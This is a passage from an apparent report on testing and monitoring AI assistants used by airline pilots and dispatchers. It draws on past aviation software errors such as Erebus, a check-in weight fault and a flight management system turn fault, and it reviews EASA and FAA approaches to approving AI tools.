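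A comparison should plant several kinds of error and give participants only as much time as the real job allows. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) put plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers and logged users' actions. Such a log can help show whether a change in presentation made people check the advice more or just trust it less.

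Because most advice is correct, a small rise in the share of correct advice that users reject can affect far more flights than a large rise in the share of errors they catch. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 recommendations and 1% are wrong. A new way of presenting them raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 70%, so users follow 30 wrong recommendations instead of 60. It also raises the share of correct recommendations they reject from 2% to 8%, or from 198 to 792. Users then reject about 20 more correct recommendations for each additional error they catch. That may be worthwhile if each rejection takes a dispatcher two minutes and each error could put an aircraft on a runway that is too short, but it would not be if a crew with a fire on board rejected correct advice to land at the nearest airport.

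## Errors that went unnoticed in service, and how operators can look for them

Some wrong answers will get past the tests, the interface and the crew. AI assistants are too new for anyone to know how long such errors usually stay in use before somebody notices them. But investigators have closely studied some errors that looked credible in conventional aviation software and data. The next three cases are examples, and none involved AI.

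### A waypoint 25 miles out of place

In November 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica hit Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The aircraft's navigation system was following waypoints that the airline's staff had prepared on a computer in Auckland. The southernmost waypoint was meant to be near McMurdo Station, an American base on the far side of the mountain.

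That waypoint had been in the wrong place for more than a year. According to a report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, the chief navigator told the inquiry that in July or August 1978 he had typed the longitude as 164°48′ east instead of 166°48′. He then compared the screen with his worksheet, which was standard practice, but missed the difference. His error moved the waypoint about 25 nautical miles west.

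The wrong route looked more sensible than the intended one, which went straight over an active volcano. It ran down the middle of McMurdo Sound, over flat sea ice and close to the route that military aircraft used. Crews also had little chance to notice the error in flight, because in clear weather they left the route to show passengers the scenery. According to another report in Papers Past, the chief accident inspector knew of no crew among those he had interviewed that had approached McMurdo on the programmed track.

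The error lasted about 14 months but affected only a handful of flights, because the airline flew to Antarctica just a few times a year. Two weeks before the accident, a captain passed over a radio beacon at McMurdo, found that the waypoint was more than two degrees of longitude away from it, and told the airline.

The correction was more dangerous than the error. Staff moved the waypoint the night before the accident without telling the crew. They thought they were moving it only about two miles, according to erebus.co.nz's *The Flight Path Controversy*. The captain had seen the old flight plan at a briefing 19 days earlier and had plotted its route on a chart at home, so he expected to fly down the Sound, but the new route led to the mountain.

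People in New Zealand still disagree about who was to blame. Te Ara's *The Erebus disaster* says the official accident report blamed the pilots for flying too low in white-out conditions, while a royal commission under the judge Peter Mahon blamed the unannounced change. The Court of Appeal later decided that Mahon had exceeded his terms of reference. Mahon also believed that the navigation staff had known for some time where the waypoint was and kept it there because the route was better. If he was right, the airline tolerated the discrepancy for part of the 14 months rather than failing to notice it.

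### Thirty-eight women counted as children

Airline staff can also find an error almost at once and still fail to get rid of it. In July 2020, a British airline's upgraded check-in system began treating passengers with the title "Miss" as children, and assigned each a standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explains that in the country where the programmers worked, "Miss" meant a girl and "Ms" a woman. Users had tested the upgrade before its release, but none of their tests covered titles.

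A dispatcher and a systems manager spotted the fault on the first flight after the upgrade, but nobody filed a safety report. Staff began changing "Miss" to "Ms" by hand for the next day's flights, and on 17 July the programmers added software to do this automatically. But the software could not correct the titles of passengers who had already checked in. Online check-in opened 24 hours before departure, and the staff who made the manual corrections did not work at weekends. On Tuesday 21 July, three flights left with wrong load sheets, the documents that give an aircraft's actual weight.

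On one of the flights, from Birmingham to Majorca, the load sheet understated the aircraft's weight by 1,244 kg. The pilots noticed that the sheet showed 1,606 kg less than the flight plan and listed 65 children when they had expected 29. The captain thought the number of children was high but plausible, because he had seen passengers change their trips at short notice before the pandemic grounded the fleet. Each pilot then calculated the take-off speeds and thrust separately, as the airline's procedure required. Since both used the weight on the load sheet, the second calculation could not expose the error.

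The take-off was uneventful, although the speeds should have been one knot higher. The air was calm, but the crew had allowed for a five-knot tailwind, so they set very slightly more thrust than the true weight required. As in the invented runway case, a margin meant for something else made up for the error. The airline then introduced a daily check of titles, a second check against booked passenger numbers and a formal procedure for both staff and bookings.

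### A turn the wrong way

A flight management system steers an aircraft along a programmed route. Altimeters read too high in very cold air, so some of these systems can raise the altitudes in a procedure to compensate. In certain Rockwell Collins systems, using this feature or editing a "climb to" altitude by hand deleted the planned direction of the next turn. The aircraft would then turn whichever way was shorter.

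That was usually harmless. An FAA safety alert explains that the turn was wrong only if the published procedure required the longer way round, which could happen on departure or after a crew abandoned a landing. A pilot could therefore use the feature many times and see only correct turns.

Nav Canada, which runs Canada's air traffic control, was inspecting an approach to Fort St John in a regional jet when the map display showed a turn in the wrong direction. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rockwell Collins, Inc. Flight Management Systems* (2020), Nav Canada assumed that only the display was wrong but reported it anyway. Rockwell Collins traced the problem to a design error that could have steered an aircraft into the ground. The directive doesn't give the date the error entered the software, so it is unknown how long the error went unnoticed.

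In October 2017 the company announced that it would remove about 10,000 approaches, roughly 35% of the total, from the navigation databases for these systems, according to AIN's *Citing Safety, Collins Zaps 10K Approaches from Navdata* (2017). The FAA's alert gave 14 December as the date for restoring them. The FAA did not propose a compulsory remedy until December 2018, and issued it in May 2020 for 2,855 units on US aircraft. Operators had until 24 June 2021, more than three and a half years after the first warning, to disable the automatic compensation (NBAA, 2020).

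### What carries over to an AI assistant

In each case, somebody saw a symptom and found a harmless explanation for it. The captain in Antarctica thought the waypoint was where the airline wanted it, and suggested only telling other crews about the distance. The captain in Birmingham attributed the extra children to changed bookings, and Nav Canada blamed the display. The captain in Antarctica and Nav Canada reported what they had seen anyway, which is how the faults were discovered. An airline that asks crews to report only errors will miss observations like these, so it should also ask them to report anything that looked odd.

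An assistant could make it easier to find a harmless explanation for an error. If the Birmingham crew could have asked one why there were 65 children on board, it might well have suggested school holidays.

AI errors will be harder to trace in one respect, because a language model may give a wrong answer to one crew and the right answer to the next. Once Rockwell Collins knew what triggered the wrong turn, its engineers could work out which procedures were affected, because the software did the same thing every time. Someone investigating a complaint about an AI assistant may ask the same question and see nothing wrong, so the airline needs a record of exactly what the first crew saw.

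### Why so few AI errors have come to light

No published report since the start of 2025 seems to describe a pilot or dispatcher who relied on wrong AI output in service, though incident databases may contain unnoticed cases. The closest examples involve other people or other kinds of software.

In KSFR's *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray* (2026), a journalist describes an AI error on a flight that had diverted to Memphis because of a storm. The passenger in the next seat asked Google's Gemini whether there was a ground stop at Dallas-Fort Worth, their destination. Gemini answered that there was none, but the FAA's website showed that flights into and out of the airport had stopped. When a flight attendant announced the stop, the passenger still seemed to trust Gemini more. A dispatcher would have better sources, but this kind of error matters in dispatch because the answer would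 have been right on most days.

*SkyDemon 'Flyable Conditions' feature reliability*, published by the British confidential reporting programme CHIRP, describes a private pilot's complaint about a planning app. The app's map of flyable weather had twice differed from the actual conditions. SkyDemon, the developer, found that a supplier had sent it wrong data in April. Neither party describes the feature as AI. The pilot noticed because they compared several sources, and CHIRP comments that not every pilot would. Instructors had told CHIRP that pilots increasingly arrived for lessons having planned only from the app.

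The number of cases is small partly because few crews use these assistants so far, but reporting systems would also undercount the errors. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of the main US confidential reporting system, explains that each report begins with an incident that someone thought worth reporting. A crew that accepts a plausible error has no incident to report, and one that recognises the error may ignore the answer. The staff who first saw the "Miss" fault fixed the bookings without filing a report. Some pilots will also be reluctant to admit using a chatbot their airline had not approved. Others may not know that AI wrote the summary they read, so their reports will describe a missed notice without mentioning AI.

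Finding an AI error can depend on one person's honesty, as a case from outside aviation shows. A woman in Kodiak, Alaska, asked Google when snipe hunting season began, and its AI summary gave a date that was right for other parts of the state but not for Kodiak. According to Digital Trends' *A wrong Google AI Overview answer got an Alaska woman cited*, the authorities learned of it because she reported herself. The wildlife officer's own Google search produced similar information, so his check might have seemed to confirm the wrong date.

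### Shadow running before release

In shadow running, the assistant produces advice on live flights, but the people making the decisions don't see it. Flight Safety Foundation's forum suggested something similar for AI in general, where organisations run it alongside their existing methods and compare the results before relying on it more. The forum also suggested validating a model in each place an organisation will use it.

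Unlike replaying old flights, shadow running tests the data feeds as well as the model. If a notice arrives 40 minutes late, the assistant has to work without it until then. An airline with 400 flights a day would collect 36,000 cases in 90 days. If the assistant disagreed with the dispatcher on 5% of them, experts would have to judge 1,800 disagreements, plus a sample of the agreements.

Running the old and new check-in systems side by side would probably have exposed the "Miss" fault before it affected a flight, because the two would have counted different numbers of children. A similar comparison would not have exposed the Antarctic waypoint error unless it used another source for the position of McMurdo.

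Shadow running an assistant alongside live operations is harder if it answers questions, because the pilots and dispatchers on duty aren't asking it any. An off-duty dispatcher could follow the flight and type the questions, but might phrase them more carefully than a busy colleague would. A ninety-day trial in summer will also include no de-icing. And because nobody acts on the advice, the trial can't measure how often users would catch the assistant's errors.

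### Reading a random sample of the advice

After release, an airline can draw a random sample from everything the assistant has told its crews and dispatchers, and have experts check it. The experts should work out each answer from the original documents before seeing the assistant's answer. The sample has to include advice for flights that went well. The Birmingham flight was one of these, so an airline that reviewed advice only after incidents would have had no reason to look at the advice given for it.

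If an error occurs once in 1,000 answers, the airline has to review about 3,000 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (the rule of three). At ten minutes per answer, that takes about 500 hours. The table shows how that number changes with the reviewers' skill and where they look.

| Situation | Answers to review for a 95% chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise every error they see | 2,995 |
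| Reviewers recognise 80% of errors | 3,744 |
| Reviewers recognise half of errors | 5,990 |
| All the errors are in 5% of the answers, and reviewers read only those | 149 |

The last row assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If all the errors concern landing distances, and landing distances make up 5% of the answers, 1 in 50 landing-distance answers is wrong and a sample of 149 of them is enough. This works only if the airline guesses correctly where the errors are. A reasonable compromise is to take most of the sample from advice that could endanger a flight if wrong, or that concerns a recently changed document, and the rest from everything else. To estimate how many errors the reviewers miss, the airline can mix in some known wrong answers.

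Random review is most useful for the errors that crews are least likely to notice. In the earlier example, an airline with 400 flights a day got a wrong answer on 1 flight in 2,000, crews reported 1 in 20 of these errors, and the first report came after 100 days on average. If there is one answer per flight and the airline reviews ten a day at random, it checks 1 in 40 and takes 200 days on average to find an error, which is slower than waiting for crews. But if the error is so convincing that crews report it only 1 time in 200, the first report takes 1,000 days on average, while review still takes 200, provided the reviewers recognise the error.

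It also means that somebody reads what pilots typed. Flight Safety Foundation's forum warned that employees may see the use of operational data as surveillance. A pilot who fears that a naive question will reach the chief pilot may stop asking, or switch to a private chatbot that nobody reviews. Removing names before the experts see the questions would help, although the airline still needs a protected way to find out who received a wrong answer.

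### Comparing every answer with another source

Software can check every answer for which a second source exists. It can recalculate each landing distance with the approved calculator, or compare each runway length with the current notices, and alert the airline's safety staff to any difference. If the check is too slow to finish before the crew reads the answer, it can run afterwards and still find recurring errors.

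The second source has to be independent. The navigator in Auckland checked his screen against his worksheet, which could at best have shown that he had copied the worksheet correctly. The worksheet contained an out-of-date position about a mile and a half from the beacon. Comparing the waypoint with the beacon's published position would have exposed both errors.

Somebody also has to act when two sources differ. The Birmingham crew compared the load sheet with the flight plan but explained the difference away. The airline's rules required a new load sheet for last-minute changes above 500 kg, but the crew did not see the difference as that kind of error. If a difference of more than 500 kg between the two documents had automatically stopped the departure until somebody recounted the passengers, the captain's explanation would not have mattered. The limit is hard to choose, though. The captain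 said that expected and actual weights often differed, so a low limit would delay many flights unnecessarily.

AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* reports that Jeppesen ForeFlight uses several AI models to interpret different types of notice. If its automated checks rely on similar models, the checks are not fully independent of the summaries. A rule that every taxiway named in the original notice must appear in the summary would be cruder but more independent.

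### Planted errors in training

Airport security has long tested its staff with artificial threats. X-ray equipment can add a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and a message then shows whether the screener caught it. Security managers can use the results to measure detection rates during ordinary shifts, and screeners get practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see.

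An airline should not copy baggage screening tests by planting false advice on real flights. A fake bomb delays one bag by a few seconds, but false diversion advice could put an aircraft on the wrong runway if the message revealing it came too late. Crews might also start to suspect that any surprising advice was a test. It is better to run these tests in the simulator, where airline pilots already do recurrent training. Airlines can test dispatchers the same way on practice flights.

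This would produce far more data than a research trial. If an airline planted one error in each of 600 pilots' training sessions over a year and 480 pilots caught it, the 95% range for the true catch rate would be about 77% to 83%. In a trial where 19 of 24 pilots caught the error, the range would be about 60% to 90%. The airline could repeat the exercise every year to see whether the catch rate falls as pilots get used to the assistant.

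The instructors need a stock of different errors, because pilots will tell their colleagues what to expect. They should use real errors from the random reviews where they can. Sessions should also include correct advice that looks suspicious, or pilots may learn to do well by rejecting everything. Pilots expect trouble in a simulator, so a year-on-year fall in the catch rate would be more informative than the rate in any single year.

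### Testing again after every change

An upgrade introduced the "Miss" fault. An assistant can change in more ways than a check-in system, because its developer may replace the model, alter the search or change the instructions, and the airline may issue a new edition of a manual. Flight Safety Foundation's forum listed version control and revalidation after significant changes among an organisation's needs.

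The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of questions with known answers and run it after each change to the assistant. The team should compare individual answers as well as the total score. Suppose the old version gets 970 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 980. The new version may have fixed 25 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. Crews have only ever seen correct answers to those 15 questions, so they may be especially likely to accept the wrong ones. Because a language model's answers vary, the team should run each question several times before deciding that a change caused an error.

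When anyone finds an error in service, the team should add it to the set, along with the circumstances in which a repair might fail. The programmers' repair for "Miss" worked before check-in but failed after it. A test with one passenger who had already checked in would have shown this. The team should also add related cases. Two years after the fault with edited altitudes, FAA's *Navigation* (2019) warned that other versions of the same Rockwell Collins systems could turn the wrong way when a crew deleted a waypoint. The FAA did not consider that an unsafe condition at the time, but anyone testing one kind of edit would have had good reason to test the others.

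The test's expected answers have to change when the manuals do. Otherwise, the test will mark an assistant wrong for following the new edition and may accept answers based on the old one. The airline also has to know when the model changes, so if another company supplies it, the contract should prevent that company from replacing it without notice.

### When to withdraw a function

A team that finds a dangerous error has to decide whether to leave the function running during the repair. If the error occurs on 1 flight in 2,000 and the operator runs 400 flights a day, a 30-day repair means about six more wrong answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on what could happen if someone acted on one, whether crews can recognise the error once warned, and how well they can manage without the function.

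If a wrong answer looks just like a right one and could put an aircraft on a runway that is too short, the airline should switch the function off. Crews can go back to the landing calculator, which takes a few minutes longer. A warning might be enough for an error that people can see on the screen, but the "Miss" case suggests caution even then. The airline in that case asked check-in staff to look out for women listed as children, and they still missed 38 on one flight.

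Withdrawing a function also has risks. When the FAA proposed disabling temperature compensation, the manufacturer Bombardier and the airline Endeavor Air objected that pilots would have to calculate the corrections themselves, which would increase their workload and lead to more mistakes. The FAA agreed that the workload would increase but considered the calculations an acceptable task for a pilot, and pointed out that its rules had never required the feature. Crews will usually be able to do without an AI assistant at first, too, but withdrawing it becomes harder to justify once they have relied on it for years and are out of practice at searching the manuals.

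A team may not know at first how far an error extends. Rockwell Collins first removed thousands of approaches. By the second revision of its bulletin, *The FMS may turn in the wrong direction* (2017), the company had dropped its advice against using temperature compensation and was preparing an easier way for operators to identify valid approaches. An airline could similarly block all questions about landing distance on the first day, then allow them again for each aircraft type as its experts confirm the answers are right.

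Sometimes a cautious default is better than either choice. If the airline had counted every "Miss" as an adult until the programmers finished, the load sheets would have overstated the weight of some girls by 34 kg each, which is normally the safer mistake for take-off performance. SkyDemon said its wrong weather data was also on the safe side, because it showed flyable areas as unflyable.

The airline should set these rules before release, including who can switch the function off overnight. Otherwise, the decision may fall to the manager who introduced the assistant and has the most to lose by withdrawing it.

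### Who can warn the people who received the advice

Fixing the assistant does not help a crew already using its wrong answer. Before the Erebus accident, the airline changed the waypoint in its computer, but the captain still had the old route on his chart and in his memory. A warning therefore has to include both the old answer and the new one, so that people can recognise what they were told.

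Aviation suppliers can usually find their customers. Rockwell Collins sent its warnings to the operators of the affected systems, and the FAA's directive lists the part numbers. That was enough because every unit had the same fault. When a language model makes an error, a list of subscribers is too broad, because perhaps 20 of an airline's thousands of crews received the wrong answer. Finding those crews requires a log of each question and answer, with the flight, the aircraft, the model version and the documents that the assistant retrieved.

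There may be no single company that has all of this information. The software supplier can search its records for similar answers across many airlines, but may not know who was flying. The airline knows who the crew were, but has records only of its own flights. With private pilots, there may be no airline involved. AIN describes a connector that lets ChatGPT use a pilot's ForeFlight data, including weather, notices and aircraft performance. If ChatGPT misreads a performance figure, the conversation is in one company's system and the figure is in another's, and neither company necessarily knows whether the pilot took off.

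ForeFlight's summaries of notices are easier to trace because each one belongs to a particular notice. When a user reports an error, the app shows that user the original notice again, and the report goes to a review team. AVweb mentions this change only for the user who reported the error, so other pilots presumably keep seeing the faulty summary until the team acts. Showing everyone the original as soon as the first report arrives would carry little risk, since at worst a mistaken report would make some pilots read a notice in its coded form.

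The airline should first warn crews in the air, through their dispatcher, and then crews whose flights have not yet left. It should also contact people whose flights ended safely weeks ago, because they may have learned something wrong from the assistant, such as a flap setting, and could use it again without asking.

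## What regulators accept as proof

An airline or developer may have to convince an aviation authority that an assistant is safe before crews or dispatchers use it. Developers can argue that an assistant needs less evidence than an autopilot because it only advises and a qualified person decides. How far an authority should accept this argument depends on what that person does with the advice before following it.

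### When a human check reduces the evidence needed

In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA described when an AI tool needs qualification, which is a formal demonstration that a tool is dependable enough for its purpose. A tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output (EASA, 2026). If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. EASA wrote this about tools that approved organisations use, not about equipment built into a cockpit, but the same reasoning applies to any advice.

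A pilot who reads an answer and finds it sensible has not verified it, because a plausible error also seems sensible. A developer whose assistant makes such errors therefore cannot count that reading as a check. The two pilots at Birmingham did more than read, but they worked from the same faulty load sheet, so their check was not independent. A dispatcher who confirms every notice on the assistant's shortlist but doesn't look for missing ones has only partly checked the output.

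Some full checks take only a few minutes, such as running the approved landing calculator. But fully verifying a shortlist drawn from 60 notices means reading all 60, and there may be no reference for checking the choice of a diversion airport. The exemption is therefore least useful for the functions that developers most want to sell.

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A crew with a fire on board may skip the landing calculator that they could run during a normal cruise. They would then be relying on the assistant's unverified answer when an error matters most, so the authority should judge the tool by that situation.

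Conventional certification likewise gives some credit for the crew's ability to deal with a failure, provided they can tell something has failed. A blank screen is usually a smaller hazard than a believable wrong figure because the crew can see the failure.

The human check can still count as evidence. If pilots caught 90% of realistic planted errors, a developer could argue that the assistant's acceptable error rate is up to ten times what it would be if nobody checked. But the developer would have to measure the catch rate rather than assume that pilots will be careful.

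### EASA's levels, and where advice sits

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do and how much authority the person keeps. The table combines the levels in EASA's March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) with Level 0 from the September 2026 paper. EASA publishes concept papers as guidance before it writes rules.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting sensor data |
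| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Summarising NOTAMs |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Ranking diversion airports |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Setting up the aircraft for an approach |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Acts on its own authority, and a person steps in after an alert | Flying one drone in a supervised fleet |
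| 3B | Acts with no person involved | A fully autonomous aircraft |

Giving advice is a Level 1B function, even if the assistant offers only one option for the user to accept or change. A product that both summarises notices and recommends alternates is also 1B, because a product takes the highest level of any of its functions. EASA tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt.

The EASA level doesn't show how much harm an error could do. A Level 1A summary that omits the closure of an alternate airport can be as dangerous as a Level 1B recommendation to go there, and the user is less likely to notice the error. At both levels the person has what EASA calls full authority, but this doesn't ensure that they will reject bad advice, since the pilots who accepted the poor route between the storms over Texas had full authority too.

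### How serious a failure EASA will allow

Aircraft engineers separately grade software by how serious a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and grade A requires the most evidence. EASA's concept paper rules out grades A and B for AI components at first, because EASA has too little operating experience with them and lacks accepted methods for the hardest requirements. If a model learned from unlabelled data, the most critical grade allowed is D.

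For large aeroplanes, grade C normally applies to failures that must occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If an assistant gives one answer per flight hour and every wrong answer counts as such a failure, then by the rule of three the developer would need about 300,000 test answers with no errors to support the claim by testing alone. This helps explain why developers want credit for the crew's ability to catch errors.

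EASA explains that engineers do not normally give conventional software a failure rate. They treat a recognised development process as sufficient evidence that errors are rare. For machine learning, if the safety assessment needs numbers, EASA also wants a cautious estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur, based on the model's measured performance. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that linking these probabilities to a safety analysis is still difficult.

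Designers of conventional systems can also sometimes assign a lower grade to each of two independent components, because both would have to fail to create a danger. EASA does not yet allow this inside the AI part of a system. Designers who duplicate a function must check that the two versions do not make the same errors, which would be hard to show for two language models.

### Rules that are still proposals

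EASA published its first proposed AI rules for public comment on 10 November 2025, in a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07). According to EASA, the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and should keep aviation as safe as it is now. It sets general requirements for trustworthy AI, which a second proposal will adapt to particular areas such as aircraft design and airline operations.

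Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses and that the second proposal was still to come. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, the draft's risk assessment grades hazards from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no impact, and combines the grade with how often the hazard is likely to occur.

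EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new version covers more AI techniques and adds Level 3.

An airline that wants an assistant today has a fairly good idea of what EASA will ask for, but no final AI rules to comply with. The gap is larger in flight operations than in aircraft design. Issue 02 covers tools for aircrew and other operations staff, which would include dispatchers, but it has no established method for assessing the tools' safety before they enter service. EASA intends to develop one as part of its rulemaking.

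Assistants will probably be the first real test of these rules. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

### Where language models fit

Issue 02 leaves language models for later. It applies only to models that learned from labelled or unlabelled examples, not to other kinds of machine learning, such as learning by trial and error. EASA classes generative language models as hybrid AI, which combines learning with logic or stored knowledge, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* still placed them there in November 2025. According to 120magl, the NPA excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact and treats generative AI as a subject for the future. The NPA also excludes AI that checks other work unless a person independently checks the AI, so a developer could not claim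 compliance with the draft by using one language model to verify another's advice without that human check.

Proposed Issue 03 goes further by bringing language models into scope, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters. Developers could use off-the-shelf models, but only where a failure would have limited consequences and after carefully evaluating the models' performance.

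EASA's approach is hard to apply to off-the-shelf models because much of the evidence it relies on concerns training data. A developer who trains a small model to recognise runways can show which pictures it learned from and whether they include snow and darkness. An airline that buys access to a general language model usually can't examine the text the model was trained on, so the airline has to rely much more on tests of the finished assistant.

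The rules also depend on the model staying fixed. EASA told Halldale that systems in certified environments may not keep learning in service, and that developers must introduce updates through a controlled and documented process. A supplier that replaced its model without notice would violate the update requirement, even if the new model was better.

### What EASA asks of advice

Issue 02 requires a developer to define the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the assistant should work. For the runway assistant, this could include the aircraft version, the flap positions it can handle and the maximum age of its NOTAM data. EASA expects monitoring to detect inputs outside the domain and alert the user. That could prevent three of the five errors in the runway example: the wrong aircraft version, the outdated runway length and the jammed flaps. Detecting the jammed flaps would require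 an automatic reading of the flap position, because the crew had not noticed the problem. The monitoring would not catch the missing braking condition or the invented number, since both can occur when every input is within the domain.

Monitoring is harder when the input is ordinary language. Software can easily detect a runway shorter than the permitted minimum, but it is much harder for software to determine whether "the controls feel heavy" describes a situation the assistant can handle. EASA names language processing among the cases where the boundary of what a system can handle is difficult to monitor.

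Explanations have to be understandable, reliable, relevant and well timed. Reliability is the hardest of these for a language model, because the reason it gives may not be what produced the advice. A developer can test this by changing the fact that the explanation cites. For example, if the assistant recommends an airport, citing its long runway, the developer can shorten the runway in the data and ask again. If the recommendation and the explanation both stay the same, the explanation was probably unreliable.

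EASA also suggests that systems may be able to estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs and pass the estimate to a monitor. It distinguishes gaps in what the model has learned, which more training data can reduce, from randomness in the data, some of which will remain. Neither category covers a notice that never reached the assistant. An authority should ask how many of the assistant's known errors came with low confidence, because a monitor that relies on these estimates cannot catch the rest.

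EASA has moved over-reliance from its ethical objectives to human factors, according to Waller's slides. It fits better there because an experiment with users can measure it. In Issue 02, EASA asks developers to involve user representatives in design, validation and approval, and to consider situations where the system performs badly. EASA's September list of questions for authorities covers training, explanations and the user's ability to override the system, but it does not include a catch rate. An authority could reasonably request one under the question of whether the human role is realistic.

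After approval, EASA wants developers to record data, set thresholds in advance and watch for a gradual loss of safety margin. Margin is worth monitoring because in four of the five runway cases the aircraft stopped safely only by using it up. Much of this data will come from pilots' own questions and flights. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots' unions, told Halldale that such data should be used only with pilots' collective consent and never to punish them. An airline that plans to review samples of its assistant's advice should therefore agree the terms with its pilots before it asks for approval.

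### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a regulation. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses, build on existing aviation rules and rely on industry standards where it can. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning, which engineers can test as a fixed product, from AI that keeps learning in service. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person and prefers to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming" at Level 2.

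ALUE, a set of tests that the FAA and MITRE later built for language models, gives developers a common way to measure performance, but a good score is not regulatory approval.

Both authorities expect to use an industry standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EASA was following the work in March 2024, and the standard was still being drafted in 2025 by a joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. A finished standard would give developers an agreed process to follow and authorities a consistent way to check it. It will probably help less with chat assistants at first, because the group began with models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service, such as a camera system that recognises runways.

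### Tablets and office computers

Many assistants will not go through aircraft certification, because they are not part of an aircraft. Whether an assistant needs certification depends on where the software runs and who uses it.

| Where the assistant runs | Who approves it before use |
|---|---|
| In the aircraft's installed systems | The aviation authority, through certification |
| On an airline pilot's tablet | The authority authorises the airline's use of the tablet and its applications |
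| On a dispatcher's computer | Mainly the airline, under the authority's general oversight |
| On a private pilot's tablet | Usually nobody except the pilot |

FAA advisory circular 120-76 limits airline tablets to applications whose failure would have no more than a minor effect on safety. European rules are similar. Landing calculators and electronic charts have qualified for years, so a developer might expect an assistant that gives landing distances to qualify too.

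But a calculator's maker can test it against its one fixed table, whereas an assistant might choose the wrong table. Calling the assistant's failures minor also assumes that the crew will notice them, which the developer ought to prove. The authority would do better to ask what would happen if the crew followed the wrong answer. In the runway example with jammed flaps, the aircraft would run off the end of the runway at speed.

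At US airlines, the dispatcher and the captain share legal responsibility for each flight. This is a further safeguard, but it works best when they judge the flight separately. If the assistant leaves a notice out of a summary they both rely on, both will sign the release based on the same incomplete information. An airline could keep the check independent by having one of them work from the original notices.

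### What pilots, developers and researchers want

ECA told Halldale that AI must meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system and that people must remain the only decision-makers. It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach their outputs. ECA also warns that an AI system may invent a solution at the limits of its operating domain without alerting the user.

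In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), ECA and the international federation IFALPA accept that AI can improve decisions and safety oversight, but they want it to support pilots, not replace them. The largest US pilots' union, ALPA, has long campaigned to keep at least two pilots in airline cockpits. The unions' interest in protecting jobs doesn't make their safety argument wrong, and the demand for equal standards would apply just as well to an assistant that threatened no jobs.

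Part of their case is weaker for plausible errors. African Pilot (2026) reports their argument that people, unlike algorithms, can recognise when something "does not look right" even if the data seem normal. This is often true, and it helped the crew of Qantas Flight 32. But because a plausible error looks right, keeping the pilot in charge does not give them a reason to reject it, even though they have the power to.

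Developers also emphasise the pilot's authority. Ryan quotes Kairós, the maker of FOR-DEC AI, as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", and reports that the company wants crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning. The developers' stronger argument is that an assistant may prevent more errors than it causes. Crews already miss notices and choose poor routes without AI, and a regulator that refuses every imperfect assistant does nothing to prevent those errors.

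EASA seems to be taking this argument seriously. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would let a system that demonstrably makes operations safer qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. This seems fair if the system has to be compared with crews who do the same job without it. Satisfied test pilots or shorter decision times would not be enough.

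Some human-factors researchers doubt that existing methods can supply this evidence. A committee of the US National Academies called for new ways to design and test systems in which people work closely with AI (*Human-AI Teaming*, 2022). Cockpit evaluations traditionally check whether pilots can read a display and use its controls correctly, which works well when the display behaves the same way every time. But two pilots who ask a chat assistant about the same fault in different words can get different advice, and their trust in it may change over months of use.

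EASA's levels only partly address this problem. Issue 02 provides new teaming guidance for Level 2 and describes a Level 2B virtual co-pilot that can talk with the pilot in natural language. A chat assistant may talk just as fluently but stays at Level 1B because it only advises. Its users could still come to treat it as a colleague, so a developer would do well to use the relevant Level 2 tests too.

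### A safety argument for finding the right checklist

Suppose an airline wants a tablet assistant that finds the right emergency checklist. A pilot describes the warning on the aircraft's display, and the assistant shows one of 400 approved checklists word for word, without adding advice. It does not cover actions that pilots must perform immediately from memory.

The airline claims that crews using the assistant will follow a wrong checklist less often than crews who look up checklists in the usual way. All the figures here are invented.

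| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows approved text | Software compares every checklist with the current manual | One tablet may have missed an update |
| The checklist is for this aircraft | The tablet takes the version from the registration, and the crew confirms it | The airline may swap aircraft shortly before departure |
| The assistant picks the right checklist | No errors in 4,000 questions, ten wordings for each checklist | Crews under stress may use other words or describe two faults at once |
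| Crews reject a wrong checklist | 95 of 100 crews caught a planted error in the simulator | They may check less after months of correct answers |
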